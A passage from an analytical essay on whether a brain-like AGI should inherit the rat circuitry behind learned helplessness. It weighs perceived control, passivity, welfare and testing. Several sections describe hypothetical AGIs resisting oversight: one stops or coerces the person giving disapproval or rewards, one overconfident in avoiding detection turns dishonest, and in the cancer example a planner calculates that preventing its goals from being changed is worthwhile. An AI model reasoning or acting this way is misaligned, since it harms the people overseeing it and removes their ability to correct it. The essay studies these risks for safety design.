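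A more serious difference is that an AGI would have more possible actions than the rat. The rat could end the shock only by turning the wheel, but an AGI that found disapproval aversive could try other ways of ending the disapproval, including stopping the person who sent the signal. Byrnes describes a similar failure, in which an AGI rewarded whenever a person presses a button ends up torturing the person into pressing it. Relief whenever it gained control would give the system another reason to look for such actions.

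Competition could make this worse. Byrnes expects that if many AGIs exist, their owners will be under pressure to loosen whatever limits speed and capability. An AGI that does not give up would be commercially attractive, so designers may make it more persistent than rats are.

### Altering it

A designer who wanted a resilient machine might raise its perceived control. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* cites evidence that people who believe they have control are motivated to act even when they have none, and that this belief predicts their decisions better than actual control does. The machine would then keep trying through long failures, but it would also misjudge risks.

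Suppose an AGI is considering an experiment worth 10 that has a 20 per cent chance of starting an accident costing 100. If s is the probability that the AGI could stop the accident in time, the experiment is worth:

10 − 0.2 × 100 × (1 − s)

If s is really 0.4, the experiment is worth −2 and the AGI should not run it, but it seems to be worth 9 if the AGI believes s is 0.95.

Excessive confidence might also weaken a system's honesty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents a debate in which a pessimist worries that people stay honest and helpful partly because they might otherwise get caught, so the same motives would fail in a far more powerful AGI. An optimist replies that people also take pride in virtues nobody observes. If the pessimist is right, a system that overestimated its ability to avoid detection would become dangerous sooner.

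Some researchers think that a high rate of reward raises perceived control whether or not the rewards depend on what a person does. An AGI trained with frequent rewards could overestimate its influence in the same way, without anyone intending it. A designer who noticed the error would have trouble correcting it, because the estimate would be one unlabelled item among millions in a model that keeps changing. Byrnes raises this problem for attempts to make a brain-like AGI safe by inspecting its contents.

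Rewarding a system for feeling in control would be worse still. Most rewards in machine learning depend on what an agent does or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist". A reward for perceived control would depend on the system's belief that it has control, so the system could earn it by misreading the evidence.

A milder alteration would change the signal but not the belief. The designer would keep the restraint on the stress response high and let the estimate of control change freely, so the system would stay calm in a hopeless situation while still knowing it was hopeless. Picrotoxin may have done this in rats, and ketamine did something similar in zebrafish. This would avoid the false belief behind the risky experiment, but the passive response would then do so little that a designer might as well leave it out.

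Lowering a capable system's perceived control would at best make it safer for a short time. The system would attempt less while it doubted its influence, but its successes would soon remove that doubt. In the earlier updating example, each success doubled the odds of control, so seven successes would raise a starting belief of only 0.01 past 0.5. An AGI doing useful work would have many more than seven.

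### Omitting it

If the designer omits only the link, nothing restrains the built-in stress response. The system should become passive and fearful after any long run of aversive signals, even one it ended by its own efforts. Serious failures at work or hours of criticism during training could be enough to cause this if the designer had set the response to trigger easily.

The failure would also appear late. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex became passive only at the next day's test, so an evaluator who watched the AGI only during the difficult task would see nothing wrong. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The evaluator would have to test both on a new task, because a machine that can no longer solve it may look the same as one that no longer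 tries.

Passivity could also do lasting damage to learning. Schulz describes an experiment by Ostrovski and co-workers in which a passive agent was trained on exactly the data that an active agent had generated. The passive agent had the same architecture and training objective, but it failed to learn the task. A withdrawn AGI would probably not learn much from watching others either.

Omitting the passive response as well would leave the link and its strengthening with nothing to act on. The response will probably be omitted unless somebody decides to include it. Byrnes quotes an argument that an AI would not resent low status unless programmers deliberately programmed it to, since people's resentment is the product of natural selection for life in tribes. The same reasoning applies to the passive response, which makes an animal withdraw after two hours of shock.

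Studies of rats with a lesioned raphe suggest that a brain-like AGI could tolerate the loss of this nucleus. But in some experiments the raphe's serotonin neurons reduced anxiety or promoted escape, so leaving out the whole nucleus might remove useful functions along with the passivity.

Leaving out perceived control would not guarantee an active system either. In Byrnes's model, an AGI drops a plan whose valence is low. If long punishment taught it to expect a bad result from every plan, it would drop them all and do nothing, even without anything like a raphe. This inactivity can last, as it did in Prasad's simulated agents, which stayed mostly still after the penalty for moving had ended.

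The system could still give up for good reasons. A planner that found that an act made no difference to the outcome would stop spending effort on it, much as a zebrafish stops swimming when its swimming no longer moves the scene around it. Control would still have benefits, since Schulz's language-model copies learned faster after having it, although they had no stress response to suppress.

### A passive system is not a compliant one

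Byrnes describes one common aim of alignment as an AGI that is trying to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do. An AGI that is passive by default would not meet this aim, because compliance requires action and a helpless system is not trying to do anything. Passivity might still appeal to someone worried about an AGI that resists correction, since rats that have received inescapable shock fight less, and a system that has stopped trying cannot easily try to escape its operators.

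An AGI that runs a chemical plant might be told to stop the reactor, report any leak, and stay within a set temperature. A passive system would probably fail at all three, since each requires it to notice something and respond. Its inactivity would look like obedience only if it had been told to do nothing.

The rats' passivity also came with heightened fear, which is a poor basis for cooperation. The passivity wore off in two or three days, and earlier experience of control prevented it. Anyone relying on passivity for safety would have to keep punishing the system and prevent it from learning that any of its actions worked, which would make it useless for the work it was built to do.

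Byrnes predicts that AGIs designed to have no preferences about the future "won't do anything of note" and will lose to a competitor's less cautious product. A company that made its AGI safe by making it helpless would face the same competitive pressure to undo the change.

### Autonomy does not depend on this circuit

A machine without the rat's machinery for control might still seek autonomy. Byrnes expects AGIs to resist oversight mainly because of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a planner the same reasons to avoid being shut down or reprogrammed and to gain resources. This argument doesn't depend on an innate drive.

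In his example, an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer about to change its goals. With invented numbers, the probability of a cure might be 0.6 if the AGI prevents the change and 0.1 if it allows it. The contingency is then 0.5, so under the planner's formula, preventing the change is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than half the value of a cure. This calculation needs only a goal about the future and an estimate of what actions achieve. Removing the stress response, the link to it and the innate liking for control would not change any of these numbers.

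The estimate of control is the only function whose removal would prevent this kind of reasoning. Without it, though, the AGI would be unable to plan a cure, so it is also the function a designer most needs to keep.

The claim about instrumental convergence is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fear of AI disempowering humanity depends on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one strong enough. Byrnes does not think convergence is inevitable. He attributes it to preferences about the future, especially the distant future, and notes that people combine these with other kinds of preferences. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that nobody needs to build AIs whose long-term goals must stay acceptable under extreme optimization.

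These doubts are about how strongly an AGI's goals would push it towards power. They do not make leaving out the circuit any more reassuring, because neither side's argument depends on how the system handles stress. Copying the circuit would not guarantee that an AGI sought autonomy either, since a rat that turns a wheel may want only relief from the shock.

### The welfare objection

In rats, default passivity comes with fear, poor sleep and withdrawal from others. If a brain-like AGI could suffer, a designer who built in this passivity to make it manageable would be harming it for convenience. Byrnes thinks such AGIs will be conscious however people design them, even if the designers try to prevent it, though he admits he has no good answers about what follows from this.

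The objection applies more strongly to some options than to others. Cutting the link is the worst option, because the system could end its immediate distress and still suffer the after-effects. Keeping everything is better when the system has control, but bad when it does not. Removing the passive response would prevent passivity but not necessarily distress, because the raphe does not produce all the effects of shock.

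Raising perceived control might make the system feel better while deceiving it. People with illusory control over shocks and noise felt no worse than people with real control. Ethicists have long debated whether a comforting false belief is good for its holder, and an AGI that acted on such a belief could also harm others.

A sceptic can reply that a program need not feel anything just because it has a variable called "passivity". Schulz and Scheuber leave harm to machines outside the scope of their article. They treat an induced state in a machine as at most a model of a disorder's process, since the definition they use requires a disorder to harm the one who has it. That is reasonable for researchers deciding what an experiment shows, but it does not help a designer decide whether to run the state for years in many copies. Since little is lost by leaving the passive response out, designers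 have good reason to omit it while it is unknown whether the state could harm a machine.

Byrnes expects people to feel concern for AGIs, whether or not AGIs deserve it. An AGI that cowered after criticism would probably attract sympathy and demands for its release, whatever philosophers concluded.

### The case that none of this transfers from rats

The most direct evidence for separating the link from the other functions comes from male rats in one laboratory. Female rats and zebrafish differ from these males, and nobody has shown that the human raphe works the way it does in male rats. If the mechanism varies this much between animals, a designer can't tell from the term "brain-like" which version to expect.

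Byrnes gives another reason to be cautious about his own proposal to borrow human social instincts. An AGI will almost certainly not resemble people in every respect, because it will grow up without a human body or community and its designers will copy the innate circuits imperfectly. He suggests that they might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry responsible for most of the behaviour. The designers therefore couldn't predict the AGI's behaviour just by looking at people. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine, and no such theory exists. The argument applies even more strongly to predicting an AGI's behaviour from that of rats.

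An AGI that became passive after uncontrollable punishment would, on that evidence alone, be only a candidate model of learned helplessness. Schulz and Scheuber describe a similar case in psychiatry. In 1958 Connell reported 42 patients whose amphetamine psychosis looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. On their account, this resemblance made the drug state only a candidate model of the illness. Better evidence came when researchers found that the same medicines relieved both. For an AGI, stronger evidence would be that an experience of control protected it by restraining a similar response in a similar way.

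Olsson and Phelps compared three ways of acquiring a fear. Some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, the people who had only been told about the shock did not react. Similarly, a hand-written passive response in an AGI could match a rat's in the situations its designer thought of and differ in others.

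The objection does not affect all the conclusions equally. The cancer example and the claim that a planner needs the contingency rest on arithmetic. The claims that a designer could cut the link cleanly, and that control would strengthen it for weeks, depend almost entirely on evidence from rats. They would hold by construction in a machine that copied the circuit, but a machine that developed its own response to stress could work quite differently.

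Designers could test what each function does by copying a trained AGI, disabling one function in each copy, giving all the copies the same aversive signals, and comparing how they handle a new task and respond to an instruction to shut down. But Byrnes doubts that tests in a closed environment would be enough on their own, and a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, in circumstances its designers had not chosen.
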